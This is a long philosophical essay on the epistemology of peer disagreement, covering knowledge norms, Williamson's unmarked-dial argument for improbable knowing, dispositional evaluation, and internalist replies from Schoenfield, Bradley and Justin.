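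Internalists can still say that their norms are *more often* usable than the alternatives, or that people blamelessly break them less often. Srinivasan accepts this as a legitimate argument, but it has to compare particular norms, and the comparison is largely empirical. She cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that we often know less about our own experience than about the world around us. If he is right, a norm about Beth's past performance may be easier to follow than one about Ann's present confidence. Ann can look up Beth's old answers in a notebook, but she has no similar record of how confident she is.

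## Knowledge and good dispositions as standards for disagreement

If Beth knows that the share is 45 dollars and dismisses Ann's objection without checking, she conforms to the knowledge disagreement norm. But she seems to handle the dispute badly, because she would have done the same if she had got the sum wrong. Some externalists accept both verdicts. They judge Beth's belief by whether it is knowledge, and Beth herself by whether the dispositions she shows tend to produce knowledge.

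Littlejohn argues in *Externalism Explained* that a belief short of knowledge is defective even when it is true, because the distinctive job of a belief is to supply us with facts that can be our reasons for feeling, thinking or doing something. He imagines Agnes, who cheats in a maths exam with an app that, unknown to her, produces answers at random. One answer in 100 is right. Agnes believes that answer, but the mathematical fact doesn't explain why she wrote it down, so it can't have been her reason. It could have been if she had worked it out and known it. Littlejohn's view is harder to accept when someone looks at a real barn that stands near fakes, because she seems to be in touch with the facts. He replies that she sees a barn but doesn't see *that it is* a barn, since a fake would have triggered the same response.

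### The unmarked dial

A knowledge standard would be of little use to Beth if Ann's objection destroyed her knowledge. The objection certainly makes it less probable, on Beth's evidence, that she knows the share. But Williamson (2013) argues in *Very Improbable Knowing* that "I don't know this" doesn't follow from "I probably don't know this", because someone can know something even when it is almost certain on her own evidence that she doesn't.

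An older example concerns a nervous examinee who thinks he is guessing the answers to questions about English history. He gets them right because of lessons he has forgotten. Internalists can deny that he knows the answers, so Williamson offers a case that doesn't depend on that kind of judgment.

You are looking from a distance at a round dial with a single pointer and no marks. The pointer can stand at any of many evenly spaced positions, and neighbouring positions are too close together for you to tell apart. If it stands at position *i*, then for all you know it is anywhere from *i* − *h* to *i* + *h*, where *h* is a margin for error that depends on your eyesight, so 2*h* + 1 positions remain open.

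Let *h* be 10 and let the pointer stand at 40. The strongest thing you know about its position is that it is between 30 and 50. You wouldn't know this if it stood at 41, because you couldn't rule out 51, or if it stood at 39, because you couldn't rule out 29. The range you can't rule out always contains 21 positions, the same number as the range from 30 to 50, so you know that the pointer is between 30 and 50 only when it is at 40.

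Williamson takes your evidence to be what you know, so your evidence leaves open the 21 positions from 30 to 50. If these positions are equally weighted, the probability on your evidence that you know the pointer is between 30 and 50 is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. In general, this probability is 1/(2*h* + 1). If the dial has ten times as many positions and your eyesight is the same, *h* is 100 and the probability drops to about half a percent. The probability that the pointer *is* in the range you know it to be in is still 100%.

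The figure is so low because it concerns the most precise thing you know. Vaguer claims do better:

| What you know with the pointer at 40 | Positions at which you would know it | Probability that you know it |
|---|---|---|
| It is between 30 and 50 | 40 only | 5% |
| It is between 28 and 52 | 38 to 42 | 24% |
| It is between 25 and 55 | 35 to 45 | 52% |
| It is between 20 and 60 | 30 to 50 | 100% |

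So the model doesn't make all knowledge improbable. Someone who claims only that the pointer is between 20 and 60 can also know that she knows it.

The model assumes that you know exactly how good your eyesight is. Williamson drops this assumption and still gets a low probability that you know the pointer was between 30 and 50. You wouldn't know this if your margin were larger than it is, but you might if it were smaller. Suppose your evidence gives a 60% chance that the margin is 10, a 20% chance that it is smaller and a 20% chance that it is larger. Then the probability that you know is at most 20% plus a twenty-first of 60%, or about 23%. As long as a larger margin is as likely as a smaller one, the probability that you know can't exceed one half.

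Replacing knowledge with rational belief does not help either. By a parallel argument, it can be rational to believe something even when it is almost certain on one's evidence that believing it is not rational.

### When a peer says "you don't know that"

Suppose Beth looks at the dial, knows that the pointer is between 30 and 50, and says so. Ann, whose eyesight is just as good, replies, "You don't know that." Ann is wrong, although Beth's evidence made Ann's claim about 95% likely even before Ann spoke. If Ann says instead that the pointer is at 55, Beth has a new reason to doubt her own judgment. In both cases it is improbable that Beth knows, but that alone doesn't mean she doesn't.

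The dial example shows only that one common argument for the loss of knowledge is invalid. Ann's reply might still deprive Beth of her knowledge in some other way, for example by making her give up her belief.

It also leaves Beth with a practical problem, which Williamson illustrates with Hamlet. Suppose it is rational for Hamlet to do something if and only if he knows a certain claim. He does know it, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he doesn't. Williamson answers that it is rational for Hamlet to act. If he holds back, he has a good excuse but no justification. By the same reasoning, under the knowledge disagreement norm, Beth should keep her belief about the pointer. If she modestly suspends judgment, she needs an excuse, although most people would expect the stubborn person to need one. Williamson grants that Hamlet is in a bad position but sees no reason to expect a theory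 of knowledge to keep rational people out of bad positions.

### Is improbable knowing an artefact of the model?

Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña think that models like this one have unwelcome consequences. In the dial case, you can know the conjunction "The pointer is between 30 and 50, and I'm almost certain that I don't know that it is." Williamson holds that one may assert what one knows, but this would be a very strange thing to assert. According to *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm* (Cohen and Comesaña 2013), he replies by comparing the speaker to someone who orders "Stand to attention!" and adds that he is almost certain he has no authority to give the order, which sounds bad even if he does have the authority. Cohen and Comesaña object that the statement about knowledge sounds bad even from people who have no opinion about what entitles anyone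 to assert things.

Their other example, from *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic* (2013), is more ordinary. Someone goes outside, where it feels like 70 degrees, and tells a person indoors that it is at least 65. A thermometer then shows that it is 69. If the margin for error is 5 degrees when a feeling is perfectly accurate, it is 6 here, because in Williamson's more detailed models the margin grows with the gap between appearance and reality. So for all the speaker knew, it was 64 degrees, and she did not know that it was at least 65. Cohen and Comesaña find this hard to believe, since we should expect an imperfect sense of temperature to be off by one degree.

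They propose that the margin should depend only on how things appear. Whenever it feels like 70 and the true temperature is from 65 to 75, one knows that it is in that range. One then knows this in every situation that one can't rule out, so one knows that one knows it, and improbable knowing does not occur on this model.

On this model, if it feels like 70 and is exactly 65, one knows that it is not even slightly colder than 65. Williamson calls this "cliff-edge knowledge" and thinks it absurd for creatures with our limited powers of perception. Cohen and Comesaña reply with the example of a well-made thermometer that displays only ranges, which are always correct. If it reads "58 to 62" when the temperature is 58, someone who reads it seems to know that the temperature isn't 57. They concede that our senses probably don't work like this over a range like 60 to 70, because when it feels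 as if the temperature is in that range, it is usually more likely to be 65 than 60.

*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that Williamson's argument about the dial requires non-standard assumptions about observational error. *A note on Williamson's Gettier cases in epistemic logic* (2024) argues that someone who defines knowledge as justified true belief can reasonably reject his view of which situations a person's knowledge leaves open.

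So the figure of 5% doesn't follow from poor eyesight alone. But Cohen and Comesaña's alternative keeps Williamson's simplification that people always know how things appear to them. Anyone persuaded by the argument about the cold morning will reject that simplification. If someone can mistake a feeling of 70 degrees for a feeling of 71, she won't always know exactly which range her feeling supports, and cases of knowing without knowing that one knows are likely to return. Their criticism is therefore most persuasive to readers who already think that appearances are luminous.

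Cohen and Comesaña's complaint about excuses doesn't depend on any model. Williamson describes a surgeon who kills a patient because a resentful technician switched the labels on two bottles. He says the surgeon has an excuse but no justification, and that the same is true of people who blamelessly believe falsehoods. Cohen and Comesaña add a careless surgeon who assumes that the nearest bottle is the right one. He too thinks he is doing the right thing, but he has no excuse. They argue that the surgeons differ because the first *rationally* believed he was doing the right thing, and that talk of knowledge and excuses leaves this out.

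Williamson responds that someone deceived by appearances is slightly irrational. Cohen and Comesaña find that implausible and point to ordinary inference. Someone who wakes up, sees wet streets and infers that it rained overnight seems rational to do so, although wet streets don't guarantee rain and she didn't yet know that it had rained. An externalist can try to do better by looking at the surgeons' habits, since reading the label usually leads to the right bottle and grabbing the nearest one doesn't.

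### Unreasonable knowledge

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio builds her account of disagreement and other troubling evidence on this idea. In *Unreasonable knowledge* (2010), she discusses Suzy, who sees that an object is red. A trustworthy authority then tells Suzy, wrongly, that red lighting is making the object look red, as it would an object of any colour. In a second case, Fred puts one red and one black ball in a bag and draws a ball 10,000 times, replacing it each time. Every ball he draws is red. Suzy still believes that the object is red, and Fred still believes that there is a black ball in the bag.

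Most philosophers say that Suzy and Fred no longer know these things. Nagel (2019), in *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*, describes two readings of such cases. Either misleading evidence can rationally undermine any basis for knowledge, or knowledge can be unreasonable. Lasonen-Aarnio defends the second reading.

Her argument starts from safety. Since Suzy knew at first that the object was red, she could not easily have been wrong about it. Afterwards she keeps that belief on the same basis. It would become unsafe only if the way she keeps it put her at risk of believing a falsehood. She could easily have given the belief up, but that doesn't make it unsafe, because safety concerns false belief, not the loss of true belief. Unless she could easily have come to think that the object was some other colour, her belief is as safe as before.

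Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that ignoring expert warnings is a bad way to hold on to beliefs, but she denies that knowledge requires a method that works well in general. She compares ignoring the warnings to using a faulty barometer that is accurate only at low air pressure. Someone who uses the barometer only at high altitude, where the pressure couldn't easily have been anything but low, can form safe beliefs with it.

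She also separates good methods from methods that are good to *adopt*. Consider the rule "believe what you see to be so, even when you have evidence that your senses are unreliable". Following it successfully never produces a false belief, since one can't see that something is so unless it is. But when their senses really are unreliable, people who adopt the rule will also believe things they only seem to see. Suzy is unreasonable because she acts on a disposition of this kind. Similarly, we can criticise how a mountaineer climbs even if she reached the summit only because she carried no spare gas and turned back dangerously late.

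Lasonen-Aarnio thinks we deny that Suzy knows because, in ordinary cases, acting reasonably is part of what explains how someone comes to know. She doubts another explanation, that we mistake improbable knowledge for ignorance. This explanation fits Suzy's case better than Fred's. Suzy's new evidence suggests that she would be right only by luck, but the draws don't discredit Fred's look into the bag. If he still knows that the black ball is there, that fact is part of his evidence, so it is unclear why his evidence would make it improbable that he knows.

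Her view protects only knowledge that someone already had. If Beth gets one dinner bill in ten wrong, she might easily have got this one wrong too. Her belief was therefore unsafe even before Ann objected, so Beth had no knowledge to lose. The view applies better to someone whose reasoning could not easily have gone wrong.

### Scoring a disposition

Lasonen-Aarnio's *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* explains what makes a disposition bad, using an example like that of Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen. Lobelia, staying in a mountain hut, works through a real forensic case and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime. A friend who is an expert in expedition medicine examines her and says that the altitude is impairing her reasoning. He is wrong. Lobelia cannot tell this from how her reasoning seems to her, but she keeps her belief.

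Ideally, people would ignore such warnings only when they are wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no human could have that disposition, any more than someone could be disposed to wear a seatbelt only on journeys that end in a crash. If Lobelia's reasoning had been impaired, it would still have seemed fine to her. So her realistic options are to always keep her belief after a warning like this or to always suspend judgment.

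We compare these by how well each does across the relevant cases, roughly the normal cases in which she receives such a warning. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than knowledge is good. Suppose, then, that knowledge scores 1 point, a true belief short of knowledge 0.5, a false belief −2 and suspending judgment 0. Suppose also that nine in ten warnings are correct and that impaired reasoning reaches the truth one time in ten. If Lobelia keeps her belief, she has knowledge in 10% of cases, a merely true belief in 9% and a false one in 81%. Her average score is about −1.5, so she does better to suspend judgment. If her friend had said only that there was a 10% chance of impairment, keeping her belief would have averaged about 0.7, which is better than suspending judgment.

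The same method applies to Ann and Beth. They can't both be right about the share, so if they are equally reliable, each is right in at most half of their disputes. Since a false belief loses more points than knowledge earns, holding firm loses points on average, and suspending judgment is better. The result changes if Beth's arithmetic has declined and she now gets only 60 bills in 100 right, while Ann still gets 95. When exactly one of them is right, it is Ann about 93% of the time. If her correct answers count as knowledge, she scores nearly 0.8 on average by holding firm in those cases. The dispositional standard therefore supports roughly what conciliationists recommend for peers, but it doesn't imply that a peer's disagreement destroys knowledge.

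The verdicts depend on which cases we count as relevant, and Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that this varies with the evaluator's interests. If the relevant cases are all warnings from an expert, most are correct and Lobelia's disposition is bad. But in the example, people don't normally suffer from lack of oxygen at Lobelia's altitude, so most expert warnings *at that altitude* may be wrong, and her disposition looks good if only those count. One could exclude the altitude because Lobelia doesn't know its significance. That seems sensible, but it brings her perspective back into a standard that was meant to depend on how her dispositions actually perform.

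### The mathematician and Faria's two norms

Williamson has an example that involves better reasoning than arithmetic done at a dinner table. In Faria's version, Mary, a competent mathematician, has just proved a surprising new theorem. She shows the proof to several distinguished senior colleagues, who all tell her that it contains a subtle fallacy. She can't quite follow their explanations, and she ignores them. Her proof is valid, and the only mistake is in their objections.

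Faria handles the case with two norms. Under the *evaluative* norm, holding firm in a disagreement is a good attitude if and only if one knows the disputed claim. Under the *prescriptive* norm, one must hold firm if and only if, in forming or keeping the belief, one shows dispositions that tend to yield knowledge in normal cases. If one's dispositions are bad and the other person's are better, one should move towards that person's view. If neither has knowledge and both have equally bad dispositions, suspending judgment seems most reasonable.

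The prescriptive norm exists to make people more likely to meet the evaluative one. Faria compares the evaluative claim that a good school is a safe school with the prescriptive rule that the school board ought to hire safety monitors. A board that hires monitors can still have an unsafe school if the monitors are negligent, and a board that hires none can have a safe school if the teachers stay late to keep watch.

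Mary is like the second board. She may still know her theorem and so meet the evaluative norm, but she breaks the prescriptive one, because people who ignore experts whose objections they can't follow don't usually end up with knowledge. Faria mentions a different diagnosis, inspired by Ernest Sosa, on which someone who wants first-hand knowledge may ignore well-qualified critics. He answers that Mary wants to share her result with other mathematicians, so their criticism matters.

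He says that Christensen's diners should not hold firm either, at least unless one of them does something more, such as carefully recalculating. In his third case, adapted from Lackey, two equally competent colleagues are counting the people who will attend a workshop, two on Thursday and two on Friday, and one colleague denies that 2 + 2 is 4. Here, though, the other should hold firm, because ignoring a peer about something so elementary tends to leave one with knowledge.

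Faria considers a simpler rule, adapted from Littlejohn and Julien Dutant: hold firm if and only if it is probable that you know. He thinks this rule and his own agree in normal cases, but he prefers his own because of abnormal ones. Suppose two brains in vats disagree about their surroundings, and only one formed its belief in a way that would normally produce knowledge. Neither knows anything about its surroundings, but the better reasoner deserves some credit for holding firm. The dial example suggests that the two rules can also give different results when no one is deceived. If Beth always believes exactly what her eyesight allows her to know about the pointer, her disposition is excellent, but the probability that she knows the most precise thing she believes is only 5%.

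The main advantage Faria claims for his prescriptive norm is that people can use it. "Be open-minded" and "consider objections" are more informative than "believe what you know". But he doesn't claim that people can always tell whether they are following the norm, or even that everyone can follow it. Ben, for example, belongs to an isolated community that decides when to sow crops by sacrificing a goat, burying it, waiting for rain and then checking whether the sun is shining at the burial place. He follows the procedure perfectly. His dispositions are bad, but he is in no position to develop better ones. Faria says that either Ben breaks the norm blamelessly or the norm applies only in communities where people can develop good dispositions.

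Either answer gives up part of what an internalist wanted. If Ben breaks the norm blamelessly, the norm allows the same kind of bad luck as the knowledge norm. If the norm doesn't apply to him, he would have to know how good his community's methods are to know whether it applies. Good dispositions can also fade gradually, so people can't always tell whether theirs are still good enough. Faria's advice is still easier to act on in most disputes, and his argument needs only this comparative claim.

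### When the two standards conflict

Broncano-Berrocal and Simion, who value true belief even when it falls short of knowledge, propose a different norm, under which someone who encounters disagreement should either improve the epistemic standing of her attitude or hold steadfast. It is unclear what Mary should do under this norm. She should hold firm if improvement depends on how good her proof and her colleagues' objections really are, but probably not if it depends on how good they seem to her. Simion later argues in *Resistance to Evidence* that people are obliged to update on available, undefeated evidence, and treats resistance to easily available evidence as a kind of malfunction.

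Nick Hughes accepts that Mary faces two standards and denies that either overrides the other. As Faria reports his view, a conflict between the knowledge norm and a norm of dispositional rationality is an epistemic dilemma. Mary violates a genuine requirement whatever she does, because she is irrational if she keeps her belief and abandons something she knows if she gives it up.

Faria replies that there is no dilemma, because only his prescriptive norm determines what Mary ought to do. If she gave up her belief, she would lose something good but would not violate any requirement. He adds that a theory of dilemmas offers her no guidance. Hughes rejects this separation of what is good from what is required, arguing that a claim about what is good often directly produces a requirement with the same content. If it is good for Mary to believe what she knows, then perhaps she ought to believe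 it. Hughes also argues that when being rational is hard, people face further requirements, such as getting training to counter their biases. Faria grants that a claim about what is good can produce a matching requirement, but denies that it does so in disagreements.

His complaint about guidance is weaker than it looks. Telling Mary that she is subject to two incompatible requirements doesn't help her, but it may still be true, just as there may be norms even if none of them is lucid. Still, Hughes needs a reason to think that losing knowledge is a violation and not merely a loss. Faria's school shows that we can often call an outcome good without requiring anyone to bring it about directly.

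Hughes and Faria differ about how Mary should regard giving up her belief if she later learns that her proof was valid. Hughes's view is that she did something she was required not to do, while Faria thinks she did what she ought to have done and was unlucky in her colleagues. Before she learns this, both can advise her to go back through the proof line by line until she understands the objection or can show her colleagues where it fails.

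## Access-based norms without transparency

Whether Mary still knows her theorem depends partly on facts outside her mind, and how good her dispositions are depends on how they would perform in cases she will never meet. Some internalists still defend norms that depend only on a person's mental states, but they don't claim that any of those states is transparent.

### Lanterns and decoys

Schoenfield (2015), in *Internalism without Luminosity*, begins with the externalist challenge to explain why norms about reliability or knowledge couldn't do the job of internalist norms just as well. Internalists could answer that we can always tell what mental states we are in, but Schoenfield takes no stand on whether that is true and looks for an answer that doesn't depend on it. Weaker claims about access don't meet the challenge. We can usually tell what we are experiencing, but this doesn't set experiences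 apart, since we can also usually tell whether there is a table in front of us in good light. Nor is it enough that we find out about our experiences in a special way, by introspection. We also have a special ability to recognise faces, and nobody thinks that norms of belief should therefore mention only what we learn from faces.

Her own answer is about causes. Paul Revere plans to light one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. Someone points out that the British may use decoys to make it look as if they are coming the other way. John Hancock doesn't see why this matters, since the plan concerns how the British *are* coming, not how they appear to be coming. But his friends can predict that adopting the plan will lead Revere to light one lantern if the British appear to be coming by land and two if they appear to be coming by sea. If decoys are likely, that will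 go badly, so he shouldn't adopt the plan. None of this requires Revere to introspect, because he just acts on how things look.

Schoenfield generalises the example with two premises. The first is that if you expect that making a plan to achieve something good will lead you to conform to a second plan, you should make the first plan only if you expect good results from the second. The other is that for every plan there is a second plan of this kind that mentions only mental states. Here she relies on Ralph Wedgwood's account of how people follow rules. Someone who plans to add salt when the water boils adds it because she believes the water is boiling, and she believes this because it looks that way to her. The water's appearance is a more direct cause of her adding the salt than the boiling is, so it better predicts what she will do.

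If Ann adopts the knowledge disagreement norm as her plan, in practice she will keep her answer whenever she seems to know it. A wrong calculation can seem as convincing to her as a right one, so when she disagrees with an equally reliable Beth, she will be wrong at least half the time. This gives her good reason not to adopt the norm as a plan, even if knowledge is the right standard for judging her belief. But Schoenfield has no general objection to externalist plans. Revere's plan was fine as long as decoys were unlikely, and the knowledge norm may be a fine plan for someone who is rarely wrong when she is convinced that she knows.

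The same reasoning limits what externalists can gain against sceptics. Someone may plan to believe that a wall is red only if she would know it. In practice, she will believe it when the wall looks red and she has no reason for doubt. So before she enters the room, she too has to think it likely that a wall that looks red is red.

Schoenfield also sketches an argument about blame, based on Sinan Dogramaci's suggestion that we blame people for their beliefs in order to change how they form them. Suppose we want everyone to adopt the knowledge norm. Ann adopts it, tries as hard as she can to follow it, and keeps a wrong answer that seemed to her to be knowledge. She could expect to do better in the same circumstances only by dropping her plan to follow the norm, which we want her to keep, so we shouldn't blame her.

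In a note, Srinivasan, who rejects the usual case for internalism, calls Schoenfield's answer convincing. Schoenfield's internalism is modest because it doesn't imply that justification depends only on mental states and because it rests on our expectations about human psychology. She accepts that internalist plans might lose their importance if those expectations changed. Her argument is also about which plan to adopt beforehand, whereas an access internalist wants a norm that can guide Ann at the table, once Beth has said 45.

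### Some norm or other

Bradley accepts Williamson's conclusion and agrees that any norm whose condition holds only some of the time will sometimes fail to guide us. But he argues that we are never left without guidance, because when one norm fails, another may be available.

To think otherwise is to commit what logicians call a quantifier shift. Every mountain may have been climbed by someone, but it doesn't follow that someone has climbed every mountain. Compare these two claims:

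- For every norm, there is some situation in which it fails to guide.
- There is some situation in which every norm fails to guide.

The anti-luminosity argument supports the first. The internalist is in trouble only if the second is true, and the first doesn't imply it.

Bradley's example is the norm that anyone who is cold ought to dance, which he calls COLD. Someone is *safely cold* if, in all nearby cases, she is cold and believes that she is. Since everyone who is safely cold is cold, COLD implies a second norm, SAFELY COLD, that anyone who is safely cold ought to dance. The figures from Ann's cold morning show how one norm can take over from another. She feels cold at 100 units or more, can know it at 102 or more, and can know that she knows it at 104 or more.

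| Units of cold | Can SAFELY COLD guide Ann? | Can COLD guide her? | Can "if you are not hot, you may dance" guide her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 102 to 103 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100 to 101 | No | No | Yes |

At 103 units Ann is safely cold but can't know it, so SAFELY COLD doesn't help her. COLD does help, because she knows that she is cold. At 101 she can't know that she is cold, but she is far enough from being hot that she can know she isn't hot. Bradley suggests that a weaker norm like the one in the last column can guide her in this case.

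This is enough to show that the externalist's inference is invalid, but it is less than Ann might want. At 101 units COLD *requires* her to dance and the weaker norm only permits it, so if she sits still she violates COLD even though she conforms to the weaker norm, the only one of the two that guides her. Bradley treats these norms as toy examples and says that a real norm would have to take account of a person's total state.

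### One long norm

He then proposes a single norm, the Uber-norm, that he thinks can always guide people. It pairs every possible body of accessible evidence with a response. If *E* is all the evidence someone can access, she ought to respond with *f*(*E*), where *f* is the same for everyone. Suppose Ann intends to make dinner, is on the border of feeling cold, and has a clear experience of red. Her total accessible evidence is just the experience of red, because the intention isn't evidence and she can't know by reflection that she feels cold. People always have some total of accessible evidence, even if it is empty, so some clause of the norm always applies.

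Bradley calls the Uber-norm trivial because its overall condition, that one's accessible evidence is *C* or *D* or one of the other possibilities, must hold. But its triviality does little to support his case. We could write the norm about charities in the same form: if Charity A is more effective, give to A, and if Charity B is, give to B. As long as one of them is more effective, one of the clauses applies to Fred, but he still can't tell which. Srinivasan also points out that a condition that always holds may not be luminous, because one may think of it under a description that hides its necessity, as "water is H₂O" does. If the Uber-norm is better than the charity norm, it must be because its clauses mention only what is accessible.

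According to Bradley, a clause applies to Ann if *E* is the total evidence that she knows, whether or not she knows that *E* is her total evidence. This is a reply to the worry that no clause would seem to fit Ann if she didn't know what her total evidence was. For example, if she is very cold but knows only that she is cold, the clause for being cold applies.

But then she may not know which clause applies, and it is hard to see how a norm can guide someone who can't tell what it requires of her. Bradley calls this the ignorance objection, and his defence centres on his reply to it. At 103 units Ann knows she is cold without knowing that she knows it. Bradley thinks this is enough, because she only has to *respond* to what she knows. He gives three examples. Speakers of English follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state, even while deliberating about how to phrase something. Huckleberry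 Finn, in an example from Nomy Arpaly, doesn't turn in an escaped slave although he believes he should, and he might reliably do the right thing in many other situations. In the third example, from Daniel Greco, someone looking at a pointer that stands at 53 can say only that it is between 52 and 54, but when she reaches for it her hand goes straight to 53.

Bradley uses the same idea to answer a regress objection that Wedgwood raised against access internalism. If Ann's reasons can justify her belief only when she has access to them, then her access helps to justify it too, so she would need access to her access, and so on. Bradley replies that whether Ann should dance can depend on her having access to her coldness even if she lacks access to that access. He admits that this may better suit a different internalist view, on which mental states can justify beliefs whether or not we have access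 to them. He defends the access version because it is harder to defend.

The reply to the ignorance objection is reasonable as an account of guidance, but it means giving up the demand for lucidity. Bradley concedes that in borderline cases a person will presumably not know that she has followed the right clause. The Uber-norm doesn't satisfy an access internalist who wanted Ann to be able to tell what she ought to believe about the bill.

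### Can Ann respond to what she can access?

*Guidance, epistemic filters, and non-accidental ought-doing* (Lasonen-Aarnio 2019) examines views that seem to escape the problem of access altogether. Bradley quotes Lasonen-Aarnio's objection to norms about how things seem. Suppose such a norm depends on whether it seems to Ann that she added correctly. It can seem so to her in one case but not in a very similar case, even though she can't discriminate the first from the second. If so, she can track the norm's condition only by accident. Since this objection is about tracking, Bradley can't answer it just by saying Ann doesn't need explicit knowledge.

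He answers that a norm that guides Ann can't depend on a difference she can't discriminate. If she can't tell cases where it seems to her that *p* from cases where it doesn't, her accessible evidence is something less specific, perhaps that it seems to her that *p* or *q*. If she can't make that distinction for *p* or *q* either, the norm must use something less specific still.

This moves the difficulty without removing it. Suppose that under the Uber-norm Ann ought to dance if her accessible evidence includes that she is cold, and otherwise ought to sit still. On the earlier figures, that evidence is accessible at 102 units but not at 101, so the required response changes between them. Ann's dispositions are too coarse to change reliably at that point. If she dances at 102, she could easily still be dancing at 101. A less specific clause might put the change at 90 units instead, but the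 same problem would arise there. In any gradual series that starts where a norm requires one response and ends where it requires another, the requirement has to change somewhere. Ann's response will change somewhere too, but because her dispositions are coarse, the two changes would coincide only by luck. This reasoning doesn't rely on any claim about knowledge, so it applies whether the knowledge involved is explicit or implicit.

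In *The Prescriptive and the Hypological*, Lasonen-Aarnio draws a similar conclusion about any norm that depends on a person's perspective, whether that consists of her beliefs, her evidence or how things seem to her. Sometimes no disposition available to her would lead her to do something when her perspective is one in which she ought to, and to refrain when it is one in which she ought not to. She may then act on the best dispositions she has available and still violate the norm.

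Lasonen-Aarnio's explanation of why we want norms that take account of a person's limits therefore differs from the usual one. In a well-known case from ethics, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts as floodwater rises. You have no idea which shaft they are in, and you have only enough sandbags to block one. All ten live if you block the right shaft, all ten drown if you block the wrong one, and one drowns if you block neither. Most people think you should block neither, and the usual explanation is that you don't know where the miners are. In *Perspectives and Good Dispositions*, Lasonen-Aarnio says instead that no available way of choosing is sensitive to where they are. The two explanations often amount to the same thing, but they differ when a person's choices can't be sensitive to her own evidence. In those cases, a norm based on her evidence fails her for the same reason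 as a norm based on where the miners are. Blumberg and Fritz (2024), in *Action guidance accessibility and subjective permission*, argue more generally that subjective normative notions are not accessible to us, however we define access.

Bradley can say that guidance requires only fairly good responsiveness. Huckleberry Finn does the right thing in a wide range of cases, though not in every possible one. This seems right, but externalist norms can also guide people in that sense. The position of the pointer is a fact about the world, and the hand responds to it well. Bradley suggests that a state can be the condition of a norm if it is integrated well enough with the rest of the person's systems, especially those that control behaviour. Mental states usually have an advantage of degree here, because they are better integrated than facts about pointers, which is close to Schoenfield's point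 about causes.

The harm done by imperfect tracking also depends on how much the required responses differ. Dancing and sitting still are very different, but the credence a norm requires can change gradually, as it does under the norm of weighing Ann's and Beth's reliability. A small mistake then does little harm, which is encouraging for conciliationists.

### Conciliating on accessible evidence

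Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, states the conciliatory view as four claims:

- **Accuracy-Peerhood:** two people are peers about a claim if they are in an equally good position to have accurate beliefs about it.
- **Independence:** a person's reasons for discounting the disagreement must be independent of her reasoning about the disputed claim and of her belief in it.
- **Equal Weight:** in an actual disagreement with a peer, she should give both beliefs equal weight.
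- **First-Order Import:** evidence about how reliable she is on a question bears on what she should believe about it.

His main example is a pair of copy-editors with similar records. One counts 76 mistakes in an article and the other counts 70.

Ann can't always know whether Beth is a peer, so an access internalist would have to change the condition. Under the revised norm, Ann should divide her confidence between the two answers according to what her accessible evidence, excluding the disputed reasoning, supports about her reliability and Beth's. Suppose, using Justin's figures, that the two friends agree and are right on 80% of bills, agree and are wrong on 10%, and disagree on the remaining 10%, with each right on half of those. Ann is then right on 85% of bills overall, but on only 50% of those they dispute.

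Suppose that Ann can't access the exact record. She can tell by reflection only that she has been right in between four and six of every ten disputes, and nothing she remembers favours one end of that range. She can't know whether Beth is exactly her peer. But her accessible evidence is balanced between the two of them, so it supports a credence of about 50% in each answer, and she can respond to that balance without working out exactly what her evidence is. If she has in fact been right in six disputes out of ten, her credence is 10 points away from the one the full record would support. So the accessible part of Ann's evidence about a peer can guide her, at least when it is this simple.

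The revised norm is also better than one that depends on whether Ann *believes* that Beth is a peer. Following David Enoch, Justin holds that people need justified beliefs about who their peers are. Someone who concludes from a coin toss that her colleague is bad at copy-editing and then ignores their disagreement is still irrational. The coin toss makes no difference under the revised norm, because she still has access to what she remembers of her colleague's record.

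Independence is harder to restate. Ann has to set aside the disputed reasoning and keep everything else, so she has to be able to tell the two apart. Justin argues that a person has to set aside only the reasons that the disagreement calls into question. In his example, Rory has read a magazine article about the Black Death. Her colleague Max, who is normally her peer about common historical knowledge, denies that the Black Death ever happened. Rory may rely on the article, because it goes beyond common knowledge. Justin leaves open whether she may rely on something she vividly remembers from school.

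If epistemologists can't yet say whether that memory counts, Rory probably can't settle it by reflection. A mistake about it could also have a large effect on her credence. If the memory is her only other reason for dismissing Max, whether she may use it could determine whether she stays nearly certain or becomes seriously doubtful. Gradual changes in credence make mistakes about Beth's record fairly harmless, but they offer less protection against this one.

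Even a fully accessible norm wouldn't settle whether Beth should conciliate, because the Uber-norm leaves open which response goes with which evidence. Suppose Beth's accessible evidence includes the figures for the dinner, which imply that the share is 45. A right-reasons theorist could pair that evidence with believing 45 whatever Ann says, and a conciliationist could pair the same evidence plus Ann's answer with a credence of about 50% that the share is 45. Bradley allows that logical principles may help to justify beliefs without being mental states, which leaves room for the right-reasons pairing. If only the way a calculation *seems* could count, the case for treating Ann and Beth alike would be stronger, since each finds her own calculation convincing.

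First-Order Import would rule out the right-reasons answer if it were established. Justin calls it a plausible working hypothesis and says the wider debate about higher-order evidence is still open. He claims that if such evidence should affect our beliefs at all, the conciliatory view probably follows. Requiring accessibility restricts which facts about Ann can matter to Beth, but not how much those facts should affect her beliefs.

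### How often people can follow a norm

If no norm is always usable, an internalist can still prefer the norms that people can use more often. Srinivasan describes this as a retreat in which internalists treat a theory's ability to guide people as one merit among others, such as simplicity and fit with intuition, and claim that their norms have the best overall balance. Merlo offers them some support in *Privileged access without luminosity*, where he argues that someone can accept Williamson's conclusion and still hold that our beliefs about our own mental states are mostly, or even always, right.

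Schoenfield doubts that the retreat will favour internalist norms in particular, since we are also usually right about tables we see in good light. Srinivasan answers that which norms people can follow more often is largely an empirical question, and that the evidence may not favour the internalist. Alison Gopnik and Peter Carruthers, like Schwitzgebel, argue from psychological research that people can be wrong about their mental states even after sustained reflection in good conditions.

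How often people can follow a norm would not be enough to rank it, though. Ann could nearly always follow a norm of adopting whichever answer is higher, but it would do her no good. Suppose that in 100 disputes she could follow one norm 95 times and improve her answer 10 times, and could follow another 60 times and improve her answer 30 times. She has more reason to adopt the second. Schoenfield's test takes account of both figures because it evaluates a plan by the results to expect from adopting it.

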